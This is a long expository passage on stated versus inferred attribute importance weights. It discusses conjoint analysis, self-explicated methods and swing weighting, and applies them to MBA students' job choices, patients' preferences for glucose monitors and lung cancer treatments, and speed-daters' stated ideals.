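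These forecasts used inferred weights. When David Montgomery asked MBA students directly what mattered to them, they ranked salary sixth, but it came first in the weights from their conjoint answers. Green and Srinivasan (1990), in *Conjoint Analysis in Marketing*, give this as an example of the problem with asking directly about a socially sensitive attribute. One might therefore expect a forecast based on the students' stated rankings to do badly.

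### Rule out, then trade off

V. Srinivasan, a marketing professor at Stanford, tried to predict which jobs MBA students would take and published the results in 1988. Studies in which people thought aloud while choosing had suggested that they often decide in two stages, first rejecting every option with an unacceptable feature and then weighing up the rest. Srinivasan designed a self-explicated method that follows these stages and used it to ask the students about jobs a few months before they chose one.

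The first stage eliminates any offer with a level that the student has called totally unacceptable, however good the rest of the offer is. The second stage scores the remaining offers. In the usual form of the self-explicated method, the student rates each level of an attribute from 0 to 10 and divides 100 points among the attributes. The researcher multiplies each rating by the attribute's points and adds the results. Srinivasan also defined importance for the students as the value to them of moving from the worst level of an attribute to the best, as in swing weighting.

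Suppose a student gives 35 points to pay, 30 to location, 25 to intellectual challenge and 10 to travel. She has three offers. Offer A would require her to fly somewhere every week, and she has said she would never take a job like that.

| | Pay (35) | Location (30) | Challenge (25) | Travel (10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer A | 10 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 800 |
| Offer B | 4 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 640 |
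| Offer C | 8 | 3 | 8 | 10 | 670 |

A model that only added up points would predict offer A by a wide margin. Srinivasan's method drops A and predicts C. Travel's weight of only one tenth may fairly describe how she compares acceptable jobs, but it doesn't capture her refusal to fly every week.

The method predicted the students' choices slightly better than a trade-off analysis from an earlier year, but the difference was not statistically significant. Trade-off analysis is an early form of conjoint analysis in which people rank combinations of two attributes at a time. If the earlier study was typical of those at Stanford, both methods predicted about two thirds of the jobs correctly.

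The two studies covered the same attributes but used different, though similar, students. Offers may have been easier to tell apart in one year than in another, which could hide a real difference between the methods or create a false one. Srinivasan also made two changes at once, asking for the weights directly and adding a stage that discards offers. Some of the success may have come from students knowing what they would refuse, rather than from knowing how much each attribute counts.

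### Adding conjoint analysis to direct questions

Conjoint analysis was in wide commercial use by then. In *A Comparison of Conjoint Measurement with Self-Explicated Approaches*, Sattler and Hensel-Börner (2007) put the number of commercial applications at about 400 a year in the early 1980s and probably over 1,000 a year in the 1990s. They thought it was popular at least partly because people presumed it was more valid than simpler and cheaper methods.

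Srinivasan and Park tested that presumption in 1997. They used direct questions to find the attributes that mattered most to each person, then gave that person a conjoint task made up of only those attributes. They combined the conjoint results with the direct answers about the full set. The direct answers alone predicted slightly better than the combination, though again the difference was not statistically significant. They called this surprising. The conjoint task added information about the attributes that mattered most, so it should have improved the forecasts.

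Other comparisons had mixed results. Green and Srinivasan listed three studies in which conjoint analysis predicted better than direct questions and two in which it predicted worse. They also looked at hybrid methods, which adjust each person's direct answers using a few judgments of whole products. Hybrids beat direct questions in six of seven comparisons, so adding conjoint data has sometimes helped. Full conjoint analysis beat the hybrids in five of the seven. However, direct questions did better than adaptive conjoint analysis, a computer interview that chooses each comparison based on earlier answers, and they took considerably less time.

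Much of this evidence comes from checking forecasts against people's judgments of further hypothetical products. This probably favours conjoint analysis, because the test closely resembles the task that produced the weights. A respondent who simplifies by looking only at price and brand can do so in both. The MBA studies are the better test because they check forecasts against the jobs people actually took.

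Green and Srinivasan concluded that the two approaches predict about equally well. They recommended conjoint analysis when there are six attributes or fewer. With ten or more, respondents can't take in whole descriptions and start to ignore parts, so direct questions or a mixed method would be better. Direct questions have since improved. *Adaptive Self-Explication of Multi-attribute Preferences* describes a web interview for ten or more attributes, designed partly because ordinary importance ratings don't make people trade one attribute against another. The paper reports that, in a test with digital cameras, the interview correctly predicted people's top choices 35 to 52 per cent more often than adaptive conjoint analysis and the older kind of direct questions.

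### Weights need a rule

Predicting a choice from attribute weights requires a rule for using them, and an experiment on job choice showed how much the rule matters. The researchers obtained weights for 14 job attributes, asking some participants for direct estimates and using policy capturing for the others. Three weeks later, the participants chose among hypothetical job offers.

The researchers then forecast the choices under two decision rules. The direct estimates predicted better under a compensatory rule, where good pay can make up for a dull location, while the policy-capturing weights did better under a noncompensatory rule, where a strength can't offset a weakness. The researchers had expected both results.

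A likely reason is that the two methods make different errors. People who judge a long series of described jobs tend to simplify, so the regression finds the one or two attributes that dominate their ratings, and its estimates for the other dozen are mostly noise. That is good enough for a noncompensatory rule such as "take the job that is best on the most important attribute", which depends only on identifying the top attribute. A weighted sum over all 14 attributes also needs sensible weights for the minor ones. Direct estimates tend to be too even, but they give every attribute a weight in the right direction.

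So the experiment can't show whether people's stated weights are more or less accurate than weights estimated by regression. It also used hypothetical offers, and the two sets of weights came from different people. Srinivasan's method doesn't need a single rule for everything, because it rejects any offer with a bad enough level on an attribute and lets all other levels trade off against each other.

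### Unstable weights and stable scores

Leigh, MacKay and Summers asked people for their weights twice in a study published in 1984, so they could measure the noise that Slovic had been unable to measure in his stockbrokers' stated weights. Martin and Winteregg, in *The Validity of Alternative Measures of Attribute Importance*, give the figures:

| | Conjoint analysis | Self-explicated method |
|---|---|---|
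| Reliability of the weights | 0.41 to 0.54 | 0.38 to 0.51 |
| Reliability of the products' predicted utilities | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Choices predicted correctly | 36% | 35% |

Both the stated and the inferred weights were unstable. With reliabilities this low, the noise formula implies that noise would limit the observed correlation between them to at most about 0.4 to 0.5, even if each person's true stated and inferred weights were identical. A researcher who found a correlation of 0.45 and concluded that people had poor insight into their preferences could be entirely wrong.

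The scores that the weights produced were much more stable, and neither method predicted choices better. Green and Srinivasan count this study as a win for direct questions, but Martin and Winteregg say it found no meaningful difference. The low hit rates can't be compared with the two thirds from Stanford, because a hit rate depends on how many options people have and how close together those options are.

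The weights change a lot from one occasion to the next but give nearly the same scores, for two reasons. First, people know which levels they like. Abba Krieger, Paul Green and Yoram Wind reported that when people answered a conjoint questionnaire twice, their ratings of the levels correlated at 0.925, while their ratings of importance correlated at only 0.574. Second, as John and Edwards had pointed out, the weights often hardly affect the order of the options.

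### How little the weights matter

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that weighted sums can predict well even when the weights are poorly chosen. Dawes brought together five data sets in which people had tried to predict an outcome from several attributes. In one, graduate students predicted other students' first-year grades from test scores, college grades and personality ratings. Dawes compared these predictions with three weighted sums of the same attributes. The first used weights inferred from each person's predictions, as in policy capturing. The second used random weights that were correct only in direction, so that a higher test score always counted in a student's favour. The third used equal weights. The figures are correlations with the true outcome.

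| What the judges predicted | Judges | Inferred weights | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Student grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Student grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings by professors | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

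The inferred weights always did better than the judges they came from, because a formula applies the same weights every time. Random weights did about as well as the inferred ones on average, and equal weights did better than either. These results undercut researchers' earlier view that the formula did well because it captured the judge's wisdom without the lapses. Dawes concluded that people are good at knowing which attributes to look at and in which direction each one counts, but bad at combining them.

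The reason is easiest to see when the attributes are uncorrelated and equally variable. The correlation between the scores from two sets of weights, a and b, is then

correlation = Σ aₖbₖ / √(Σ aₖ² × Σ bₖ²)

If a student's true weights for four attributes are 4, 3, 2 and 1, and a forecaster who knows nothing about her gives each attribute a weight of 1, the top of the fraction is 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10. The sum of the squared weights is 30 for her and 4 for the forecaster, so the correlation is 10 / √120 = 0.91. If the scores are normally distributed, the forecaster and the student agree on the better of two random offers 87 per cent of the time. Even a forecaster who reverses her weights to 1, 2, 3 and 4 gets a correlation of 20 / 30 = 0.67 and agrees with her on 73 per cent of pairs.

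The same calculation applies to the MBA students and their salaries. Suppose that a student's true weights for the eight attributes run from 8 for salary down to 1, and that he ranks salary sixth when asked but keeps the others in the right order. He then gives salary a 3, and each of the five attributes he ranks above it gets one point too many. Although he has misjudged or misreported the attribute that matters most to him, the scores from his stated weights still correlate at 189 / 204 = 0.93 with the scores from his true ones, and the two sets of scores agree on which job is better in 88 per cent of pairs.

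The attributes of job offers may well be negatively correlated, like those of flats, because a dull job in an unpopular town has to pay well to attract anyone. That would weaken Dawes's result. If every pair of the four attributes correlates at −0.2, equal weights and weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 give scores that correlate at 0.79, compared with 0.91 when the attributes are uncorrelated. If every pair correlates at −0.3, the scores correlate at 0.53.

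Green and Srinivasan were less worried about negative correlations. They pointed out that the average correlation among t attributes can't fall below −1/(t − 1), which is −0.2 for six attributes, and considered this close enough to zero. But when six equally variable attributes reach that limit, every option has the same equally weighted total, so equal weights can't distinguish between them. How much the weights matter for real job offers therefore depends on how close the average correlation among their attributes is to this limit, which the hit rates don't measure.

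### Right forecasts without self-insight

The forecasts predicted two thirds of the jobs, while guessing would have predicted less than 30 per cent. To test self-insight, though, they should be compared with forecasts that use each student's ratings of the levels with equal weights, not with guessing. If the equal-weight forecasts also got about two thirds right, the students' stated weights would have added nothing. Another test would be to replace each student's weights with a classmate's and see how far the hit rate dropped.

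Green and Srinivasan report that models fitted to each person predict significantly better than models fitted to a whole group. Differences in people's weights could explain this, but job seekers also differ in which levels of an attribute they like. For example, one student may want to live in New York while another wants to avoid it. A forecaster who knows this will do well with almost any positive weight for location. A student can know where she wants to live without knowing how much salary she would give up for it.

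Answering questions about job preferences may also change the choice those answers are meant to predict. A student who has spent half an hour in January thinking about pay and travel may compare her offers more systematically in May, or try to act on what she said. In *Models of Job Preference for Stanford MBA's '78*, Montgomery and Wittink (2009) examined whether doing the conjoint task affected how predictable the students' job choices were. They found a difference and thought it was probably due to something like a testing effect, in which taking a test changes later behaviour. If stating a preference makes people act on it, a match between the stated preference and the later choice is weak evidence that the preference existed beforehand.

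Bad forecasts don't prove a lack of self-insight either. A student may answer accurately in January, but by May a partner may have found work in another city, or a company may have withdrawn an offer. Some studies of parents left less time for such changes, because the parents made the decision a day after stating their weights.

### Agreement among direct methods

Prediction is thus a lenient test of weights, and comparing the weights themselves is a much stricter one. *A comparison of importance weights and willingness-to-pay measures* (Louviere and Islam, 2008) compared two direct methods with two measures derived from discrete choice experiments. In one direct method, people divided points among the attributes. In the other, best-worst scaling, they saw small sets of attributes and picked the most and least important in each. The two direct methods agreed well with each other, as did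 the two choice-based measures, but the direct methods agreed less well with the choice-based measures.

People's direct answers were too consistent from one question to another to be simply random, but they differed from what people's choices implied. People may have been reporting how important each attribute is in general, apart from any particular set of options, or a shared theory of what ought to matter.

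Louviere and Islam used choice experiments as the standard because earlier studies had found that they predict behaviour outside the laboratory. This is reasonable for forecasting, but it assumes that stated importance is wrong whenever the two methods disagree. In their own results, the inferred weights appeared to depend on which other attributes the researcher included, which is a reason for caution.

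Studies of job seekers show a similar gap. *On Job Attribute Preferences among Graduates under Conjoint Analysis* compared self-stated weights with conjoint weights for 307 graduate students and found a significant difference. In the conjoint results, career development mattered most, followed by income and location, and fit with the student's interests mattered least.

Montgomery and Ramus got much closer agreement from 759 MBA students about to graduate in 2003. The students did an adaptive conjoint task with 14 attributes and then said how much salary they would give up to work for certain kinds of company. On average they would give up $8,959 for one that cared about its employees, $8,087 for an ethical one, $4,451 for one committed to environmental sustainability and $3,645 for one that cared about its community. These four averages correlated at 0.985 with the average conjoint weights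 for the same attributes.

The correlation covers only four points, each an average over hundreds of students, so it doesn't show whether any one student's two answers agreed. The conjoint program also asked students directly about importance before showing them comparisons, so the two methods weren't independent. Because the survey was anonymous, Montgomery and Ramus couldn't check either set of answers against the jobs the students took.

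The dollar figures do show a problem with asking about attributes one at a time. They add up to 25,142 dollars, but when the researchers asked about a company with all four virtues, the students would give up only 14,902. A forecast that added the separate answers would overestimate the appeal of such a company by about 10,000 dollars a year. Part of the reason may be that the virtues overlap, since a company that treats its staff badly would hardly count as ethical. Green and Srinivasan warn that direct questions can count such attributes twice, whereas someone looking at a whole option can notice the overlap.

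### Forecasting a person and forecasting a market

Sawtooth Software, which sells the best-known program for adaptive conjoint analysis, also had doubts about direct questions. In its program, respondents said how important the difference between the best and worst level of each attribute was to them, and their answers were the starting point for the comparisons that followed. The question specified the range, as Srinivasan had recommended, but respondents still tended to call most attributes important, which made the final weights too even.

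In 2004 Sawtooth Software's researchers reported an experiment in which some respondents skipped the importance questions. *Omitting the "Importance" Question* summarises the results of the full paper, *The "Importance" Question in ACA: Can It Be Omitted?* The experiment was part of a commercial survey for an unnamed client about an online information service with 20 attributes. The researchers analysed answers from 1,419 people in three groups. One group answered 20 importance questions and then compared 14 pairs of products. The other two skipped the importance questions and compared 20 pairs. The program started from equal weights for one of these two groups, and from the average weights of earlier respondents for the other.

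Every respondent then picked the best and worst product in each of six more sets of three. The researchers predicted each person's picks and the share of all respondents who would choose each product.

| | Individual picks predicted correctly | Average error in predicted shares (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| With importance questions | 67.9% | 6.8 |
| Same people, importance answers thrown away | 66.7% | 6.7 |
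| No importance questions, equal starting weights | 66.2% | 6.4 |
| No importance questions, starting weights from earlier respondents | 65.6% | 5.9 |

Without the importance questions, the forecasts of individual choices got slightly worse, but the forecasts of group shares got better. This can happen because mistakes about individuals may cancel out in the group shares, though not if they all go in the same direction. If a forecaster expects ten people to choose product A and another ten to choose product B, and each group chooses the other product, all twenty forecasts are wrong but the predicted shares are exactly right.

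Direct answers seem to contain some real information about the person and some bias that people share. The information helps predict that person's choices, especially because the estimation method, hierarchical Bayes, otherwise fills gaps in individual data with the group's average, but the bias distorts the shares. Two attributes concerning leisure content came out as less important when the importance questions were included. The researchers suspected that people didn't like to say they wanted leisure content as much as material for work, and the client's earlier research had also suggested that leisure content was quite important to users. Like the MBA students with salary, people may have played down an attribute that didn't reflect well on them.

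The second row of the table is the most informative because it uses the same people and the same 14 comparisons as the first. Dropping their importance answers reduced the error in the shares by only 0.1 points and worsened individual forecasts by only 1.2 points. So most of the improvement in share error in the other two groups probably came from the six extra comparisons, or from chance, since the researchers couldn't test whether the differences in share error were statistically significant.

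Sawtooth Software says that a second, international study with ten attributes confirmed the findings, and it has since let customers leave out the importance questions. It argues that most customers care more about market shares than about individuals. A careers adviser, however, may want to predict which offer one particular student will take, and based on these results could do so slightly better by asking the student what matters to her.

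## Patients choosing treatments and devices

In medicine, people often want to know the weights themselves, and a model can predict choices correctly even if its weights are wrong. A regulator deciding whether a drug's benefits justify its side effects needs to know what side effects patients would accept for those benefits. Health researchers often estimate this with discrete choice experiments, which require large samples and specialist statistics. Swing weighting is simpler and works with fewer patients, so two research teams had the same patients do both and compared the results.

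The comparison is a fairer test of direct questions than most comparisons, because swing weighting and the importance formula both weight the change from an attribute's worst level to its best. If patients know their preferences and use the scale as instructed, the two methods should give similar weights.

### Choosing a glucose monitor

People with diabetes have to check their blood sugar, traditionally by pricking a finger several times a day. Newer devices use a sensor on the skin. In *Discrete choice experiment versus swing-weighting*, Whichello, Smith and colleagues (2023) studied what 459 Dutch adults with diabetes wanted from such a device. In the choice experiment, each patient chose 12 times between two imaginary devices, and each time said whether they would prefer the ordinary fingerprick test. In the swing-weighting exercise, the patients ranked seven improvements and then scored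 them, with 100 points for the top one. Half did the choice experiment first, but the order made little difference.

The last column of the table applies the importance formula to the published utilities.

| Attribute, from worst to best level | Swing weighting | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| Cost (250 to 25 euros a month) | 17% | 53% |
| Precision (less accurate than a fingerprick to equally accurate) | 16% | 15% |
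| Fingerpricks (four a day to none) | 15% | 9% |
| Information (current level only to a graph of the day) | 14% | 4% |
| Effort (high to low) | 13% | 5% |
| Skin irritation (35% chance to none) | 12% | 11% |
| Alarms (no to yes) | 12% | 4% |

Both methods put cost first and precision second. But the largest swing weight was only 1.4 times the smallest, while the largest weight inferred from choices was 14.9 times the smallest.

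The design explains a small part of the gap. The devices in the choice experiment needed at most two fingerpricks a day and moderate effort. Only the ordinary fingerprick test needed four pricks and high effort, so the swing-weighting exercise covered wider ranges for these two attributes. Doubling their utility ranges to allow for this would still leave cost with 46 per cent of the inferred weight.

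Averaging probably explains more, since patients with opposite priorities can have flat weights on average. Whichello and colleagues also calculated weights from the rankings alone, using a rule that gives the first of seven attributes 37 per cent and the last 2 per cent. This rule gives every patient uneven weights, yet the averages ran only from 11 to 18 per cent. This can happen only if patients rank the attributes differently. The points also varied a lot between patients. The weight of cost, for example, averaged 17 per cent with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. The researchers, however, concluded that flat weights were probably characteristic of swing weighting itself.

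Some of this variation may reflect carelessness or confusion rather than real differences in preference. Patients rated swing weighting as harder to understand and answer than the choice questions, and 165 people dropped out during it, compared with 101 during the choices. Random rankings pull average swing weights towards equality, whereas random choices leave the inferred shares roughly unchanged.

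The choice-based shares also give more influence to people with strong preferences, because the researchers averaged the utilities before calculating the shares. Suppose one patient has a utility range of 9 for cost and 1 for alarms, and another has 1 for each. Cost's share is 90 per cent for the first patient and 50 per cent for the second, an average of 70 per cent. Averaging the utility ranges first gives 5 for cost and 1 for alarms, so cost's share becomes 83 per cent.

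### Survival and side effects in lung cancer

The second comparison largely avoids these problems with averaging. Veldwijk, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Discrete Choice Experiment with Swing Weighting to Estimate Attribute Relative Importance*, surveyed 158 patients in Italy and 149 in Belgium who had the most common type of lung cancer. The patients made 12 choices, each between two treatments, and ranked and scored five improvements in the same way as the diabetes patients. For both methods, the researchers calculated each patient's shares before averaging them.

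| Attribute, from worst to best level | Italy, stated | Italy, inferred | Belgium, stated | Belgium, inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving five years (10% to 40%) | 33% | 63% | 31% | 59% |
| Risk of extreme tiredness (60% to 10%) | 19% | 16% | 22% | 20% |
| How the treatment is given (24-hour drip to tablets) | 18% | 5% | 16% | 2% |
| Risk of lasting skin problems (40% to 10%) | 16% | 8% | 18% | 8% |
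| Hair loss (complete to none) | 14% | 8% | 13% | 10% |

Nearly all patients agreed that survival mattered most. When Veldwijk and colleagues calculated weights from the rankings alone, survival averaged 43 per cent in Italy and 42 per cent in Belgium, close to the 46 per cent it would have got if every patient had ranked it first. Survival therefore got only a third of the stated weight because patients spread their points fairly evenly across the attributes, not because they disagreed about which mattered most.

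Survival received 100 points, a third of the total, so the other four improvements must have received about 50 points each, which under the instructions meant half as important as survival. In the Italian patients' choices, they averaged only about a seventh of the importance of survival.

The difference would matter to a regulator. If each percentage point of five-year survival is worth the same, the Italian patients' stated weights imply that avoiding complete hair loss is worth about 13 percentage points, while their choices imply about 4. It seems unlikely that many of them meant to value it as highly as their stated weights imply.

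The two methods agreed better on the order of the attributes than on their weights. Veldwijk and colleagues compared each patient's two rankings using weighted kappa, a measure on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, and got 0.53 to 0.55. Some of that agreement may reflect nearly everyone putting survival first both times.

### Points that cost nothing

Both surveys let patients give every attribute up to 100 points, so a patient who thought tiredness was very important could score it 90 without taking points away from survival. Over 55 per cent of the diabetes patients gave the same number of points to at least two attributes. Veldwijk and colleagues suspected an equivalence bias, a tendency to spread points evenly, which undervalues the most important attributes and overvalues the least important.

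They asked 14 of the Italian patients a stricter question, which was to divide 100 points among the five improvements. The resulting weights were closer to the ones inferred from choices. This suggests, though only weakly with so few patients, that the free scale caused part of the flatness. Both teams had avoided the stricter question because earlier research had found it less reliable. Its answers also depend on how many items are on the list and which ones, a drawback that *Expanding the use and interpretation of patient-centric cardiovascular clinical trial endpoints* describes for scoring outcomes in heart trials.

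Ordinary importance ratings have the same problem as free points, and usually don't specify an improvement to rate. In *Physician preferences for prescribing Chinese patent medicines during pregnancy*, 198 doctors rated a medicine's effectiveness as slightly more important than the safety of the fetus. Their choices, however, depended mostly on the safety of the fetus, and effectiveness had less than 6 per cent of the weight. Having prescribed the medicine before got 14 per cent of the total in the ratings, but only 1 per cent in the choices.

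Both attributes are very important in a medicine, so a doctor who rates both highly has answered the question correctly. The difference doesn't mean that the doctors secretly cared little about effectiveness, and the researchers warned against reading it as a subconscious preference. They pointed out that the doctors rated one attribute at a time, and that people may use the scale in their own way or want to give a respectable answer.

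The choices also made safety look as important as possible. Some of the imaginary medicines had a significant effect on the fetus, and the doctors had to prescribe one of the two options. Nearly two thirds of the utility range for safety lay between a significant effect and a minor one. In practice, a doctor who would never prescribe a medicine that significantly harms the fetus chooses only among medicines that don't, so that part of the range would matter little.

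### The range people have in mind

People who ignore an attribute's range in the survey may answer about a range they know from experience. A study of colon cancer screening shows how much this could matter. *Using a discrete choice experiment to inform the design of programs* (Pignone, Crutchfield and colleagues, 2014) surveyed 150 people aged 50 to 75 in rural North Carolina, most of whom had low incomes and had never been screened. Each chose 16 times between two screening programmes and no screening. The programmes differed in the tests on offer, the travel time, the fee or reward for being tested, and the share of any follow-up costs that the patient would pay. Afterwards, they named the most important of these four attributes.

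For 66 of 148 people (45 per cent), the attribute they said was most important was also the most important one in their choices. The researchers called this moderate agreement, but about 33 per cent would have matched by chance, given how often each attribute came first under each method.

Most of the disagreement was about the tests on offer. When asked directly, 48 people said the tests were the most important attribute, but the tests mattered most in the choices of only 12. Of those 48, 39 had based their choices mainly on one of the two kinds of cost.

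These people may have been right about themselves. The fee in the choices ranged from a 100-dollar reward to a 1,000-dollar charge. For 87 per cent of the participants, household income was below 30,000 dollars a year. The average utility of the fee varied by 6.16 over the full range, but by only 1.23 between a 10-dollar reward and a 100-dollar charge. That is about the same as the difference of 1.21 between the best and worst sets of tests. Someone thinking of an ordinary charge could therefore say that the tests mattered as much as the fee, and still reject every programme that cost 1,000 dollars.

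Researchers can test for range neglect by changing an attribute's range and checking whether the stated weights change in proportion. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, found that people adjusted their answers too little. The error was larger when people judged the ratios of importance directly than when the researchers estimated the weights by regression.

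Von Nitzsch and Weber measured the adjustment with an index on which 0 means none and 1 means full. According to Monat, their results ran from 0.17 to 0.75 and averaged 0.34. The weights they collected for a range that people found intuitive were no better than the others. This counts somewhat against Monat's remedy, which relies on people having a range in mind that suits their weights.

Fischer compared three methods in the two experiments of *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*. Monat gives these results on the same index:

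| Method | Adjustment to the range |
|---|---|
| Direct importance ratings | 0.12 |
| Swing weighting | 0.62 |
| Trade-offs between attributes | 0.63 to 0.78 |

Fischer's explanation was that the more a question makes people compare a change in one attribute with a change in another, the more they take the range into account. *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight* reports a later experiment in which direct ratio judgments were again much less sensitive to the range than swing weights or trade-offs.

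Swing weighting is therefore an improvement on ratings, but an adjustment of 0.62 still leaves a large error. At that level, Monat's car buyer would have cut the weight of price from 70 per cent to only 51 per cent, instead of 18. The diabetes and lung cancer patients may have done worse than Fischer's participants, because they did swing weighting alone online and it was designed for an interview with a trained facilitator.

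Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, suggested that people have a plausible range in mind when they judge importance and see no reason to change their weights when an experimenter alters the list of options. This is a more charitable explanation than neglect, and experiments by Jane Beattie and Jonathan Baron, which Monat describes, fit it. In five of the six experiments, the range had no effect on the weights. The exception used made-up scales of leadership and interpersonal skills, for which people couldn't have had a range in mind already.

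If this is right, stated and inferred weights should agree better when everyone understands the levels in the same way. *A discrete choice experiment of preferences for genetic counselling among Jewish women* (Peacock, Apicella and colleagues, 2006) provides an example. The women, who had taken part in a genetic testing programme for breast cancer risk, ranked four things that a counsellor might discuss. They then chose between appointments with no, some or a lot of discussion of each. In the ranking, more than 60 per cent put information about cancer and genes first, and more than half put help with deciding whether to be tested last. The choices of 193 women gave the same order, with information nearly nine times as important as help with deciding. These are group results, so individual women's rankings may still have differed from their choices.

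None of these patient studies varied the attribute ranges, so they can't show how much of the gap is due to range neglect. Repeating the glucose monitor study with the highest cost lowered from 250 to 50 euros a month could show this. If patients neglect the range, the swing weight of cost would stay near 17 per cent while the weight inferred from choices fell sharply.

### Attributes people say they ignored

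The distortion could come from the choice experiments, even though the inferred weights have served as the standard so far. Comparing two treatments on five or seven attributes, 12 times in a row, is tiring. A patient who starts to look only at survival or cost will appear to care about nothing else, even if she would consider every attribute before a real decision.

People are more likely to overlook attributes when choices are more complex. In *Lost in the crowd*, researchers tracked the eyes of 32 people choosing between conventional and complementary medicine. In the simplest choices, 88 to 100 per cent of participants looked at every attribute at least once, but only about half did so in the most complex. Even so, the average person missed less than half an attribute per choice.

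People may look at an attribute without using it, so researchers also try to infer from the choices which attributes people ignored. They sort people statistically into groups and fix the weight of one or more attributes at zero in each group. In *Attribute nonattendance in COVID‐19 vaccine choice*, a study of the Chinese public, only 9.5 per cent of people appeared to consider all four attributes of a vaccine, and 73 per cent appeared to ignore the price.

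A person who ignores the price because she is tired makes the same choices as one who considers it and doesn't care, but the weights inferred from those choices are misleading only for the tired person. *Discrete choice analysis of health worker job preferences in Ethiopia* is about this difficulty of telling ignored attributes from differences in taste.

Reminding people to pay attention can help show whether their choices reflect real concerns or shortcuts. *Would a simple attention-reminder in discrete choice experiments affect heuristics* describes a survey about facilities at livestock markets, with a reminder partway through. In a model that sorted people into groups using one attribute, all of them or none, the share who seemed to decide by the market fee alone fell from 77 to 49 per cent after the reminder. This suggests that much of the apparent concern with the fee was a shortcut.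 The share who used every attribute didn't rise in this model, but it rose from 6 to 18 per cent in another, which had groups that used pairs of attributes. The share of people who seem to ignore an attribute evidently depends on which groups the researcher includes in the model.

Asking people which attributes they ignored would be simpler. Hess and Hensher (2010), in *Using conditioning on observed choices to retrieve individual-specific attribute processing strategies*, checked such answers against choices. In their survey, 205 drivers in Sydney each chose 16 times between their current route and two alternatives. The routes differed in time in free-flowing traffic, time in slow traffic, variability of travel time, running costs and tolls. Afterwards, each driver said which of the five attributes they had ignored.

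Tolls should have no weight in the choices of a driver who really ignored them. Hess and Hensher therefore estimated separate weights for drivers who said they had ignored an attribute and for those who didn't. In the simpler of their two models, drivers who said they had ignored tolls still gave them 39 per cent of the weight that other drivers did. The figure was 44 per cent for running costs and 58 per cent for time in slow traffic. For the other two attributes, drivers who said they had ignored them gave them at least as much weight as other drivers did, though the differences could have been due to chance.

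Hess and Hensher then inferred from each driver's choices which attributes that driver had ignored. They counted an attribute as ignored when the uncertainty about its weight was more than twice the estimated weight, a threshold they admitted was rather arbitrary. Although 61 drivers said they had ignored variability and 60 appeared to have done so, only 19 drivers were in both groups, and chance alone would have produced about 18. None of the 32 drivers who said they had ignored time in slow traffic appeared to have done so.

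When Hess and Hensher re-estimated the weights using the inferred groups, the weights were close to zero for the attributes that drivers had apparently ignored. They took this as a sign that the inferred groups might be more accurate than the drivers' own statements. This is weak evidence, because they had grouped the drivers by which weights were close to zero in the same 16 choices. *Stated Choice design comparison in a developing country* describes the research on which method is better as inconclusive and uses both.

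The drivers may have said "I ignored it" when they meant "it didn't matter much", or they may have ignored the attribute only some of the time. Hess and Hensher (2013), in *Making use of respondent reported processing information to understand attribute importance*, built the first possibility into a model of 237 drivers from the same survey. They assumed that each attribute had a hidden importance for each driver, which affected the driver's choices, whether the driver reported ignoring it, and how the driver ranked it among the five attributes. The results fitted this assumption for four of the attributes. Drivers whose choices suggested they cared less about tolls were also more likely to rank tolls low and to say they had ignored them.

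Variability was the exception, because drivers who were more sensitive to it in their choices were more likely to say that they had ignored it. Hess and Hensher blamed the way the survey presented this attribute, as a number of minutes more or less than the expected time. Drivers who misunderstood it could have responded to the number without realising that the later question referred to it. In that case, the mismatch would come from the survey's design and wouldn't show that drivers didn't know their own preferences.

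The driver studies therefore give some support to both sets of weights. The attributes people said they ignored tended to matter less to them, but taking those statements literally would set many weights to zero that should only be smaller.

There is little sign that shortcuts produced most of the concentration in the patients' weights. Only 19 of the 459 people in the glucose monitor study always chose the option with the best level of one particular attribute, and leaving them out hardly changed the results. Most of the lung cancer patients said the choices were easy. Some patients could still have relied too heavily on cost or survival without following a strict rule. But Fischer's participants also gave the most important attribute more weight in trade-off judgments than in importance ratings or swing weights, even though they only had to match a change in one attribute against a change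 in another, rather than compare whole options with seven attributes.

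## Romantic partners: what people ask for and whom they like

Participants in a choice experiment read the level of every attribute from a table. On a first date, people have to judge how funny or ambitious the other person is, and traits that no questionnaire mentions may affect them too. Psychologists who study attraction can't set the levels of the attributes, but they can ask people to rate the partners they meet and see which traits correlate with liking. They call the stated weights for a partner's traits "ideals".

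### Four minutes at a table

Eastwick and Finkel (2008), in *Sex Differences in Mate Preferences Revisited*, studied 163 undergraduates who went speed-dating at Northwestern University. One to two weeks beforehand, the students rated from 1 to 9 how important it was for an ideal partner to be physically attractive, to have good earning prospects and to be personable (friendly and dependable, for example). They also rated how much each trait would matter in deciding whether to see someone again after a four-minute date. Each student then met 9 to 13 people of the opposite sex. After each date, they rated the person on the same traits and reported how much desire and chemistry they felt. Later, they said yes or no to each person on a website.

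A dozen dates are enough to estimate a rough weight for each student. If one student's desire rises by 0.9 points for every extra point of attractiveness he sees in his dates, and another's rises by 0.2, then attractiveness affects the first student's desire more. These slopes are inferred weights. If the students knew what attracted them, those who had called attractiveness more important should have had steeper slopes for it.

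In Eastwick and Finkel's speed-dating study, students who said a trait mattered more to them in an ideal partner were not more attracted to people who had it. The correlation between a trait's stated importance and how strongly it predicted desire was 0.03 for attractiveness, 0.14 for earning prospects and −0.04 for being personable. Eastwick and Finkel calculated 72 such correlations, using different measures of the students' reactions and different versions of the stated weights. All 72 lay between −0.20 and 0.18. Two were significantly positive and one was significantly negative, which is about what chance would produce. Other researchers who compared speed-daters' stated preferences with their yes-or-no decisions found correlations from 0.00 to 0.17.

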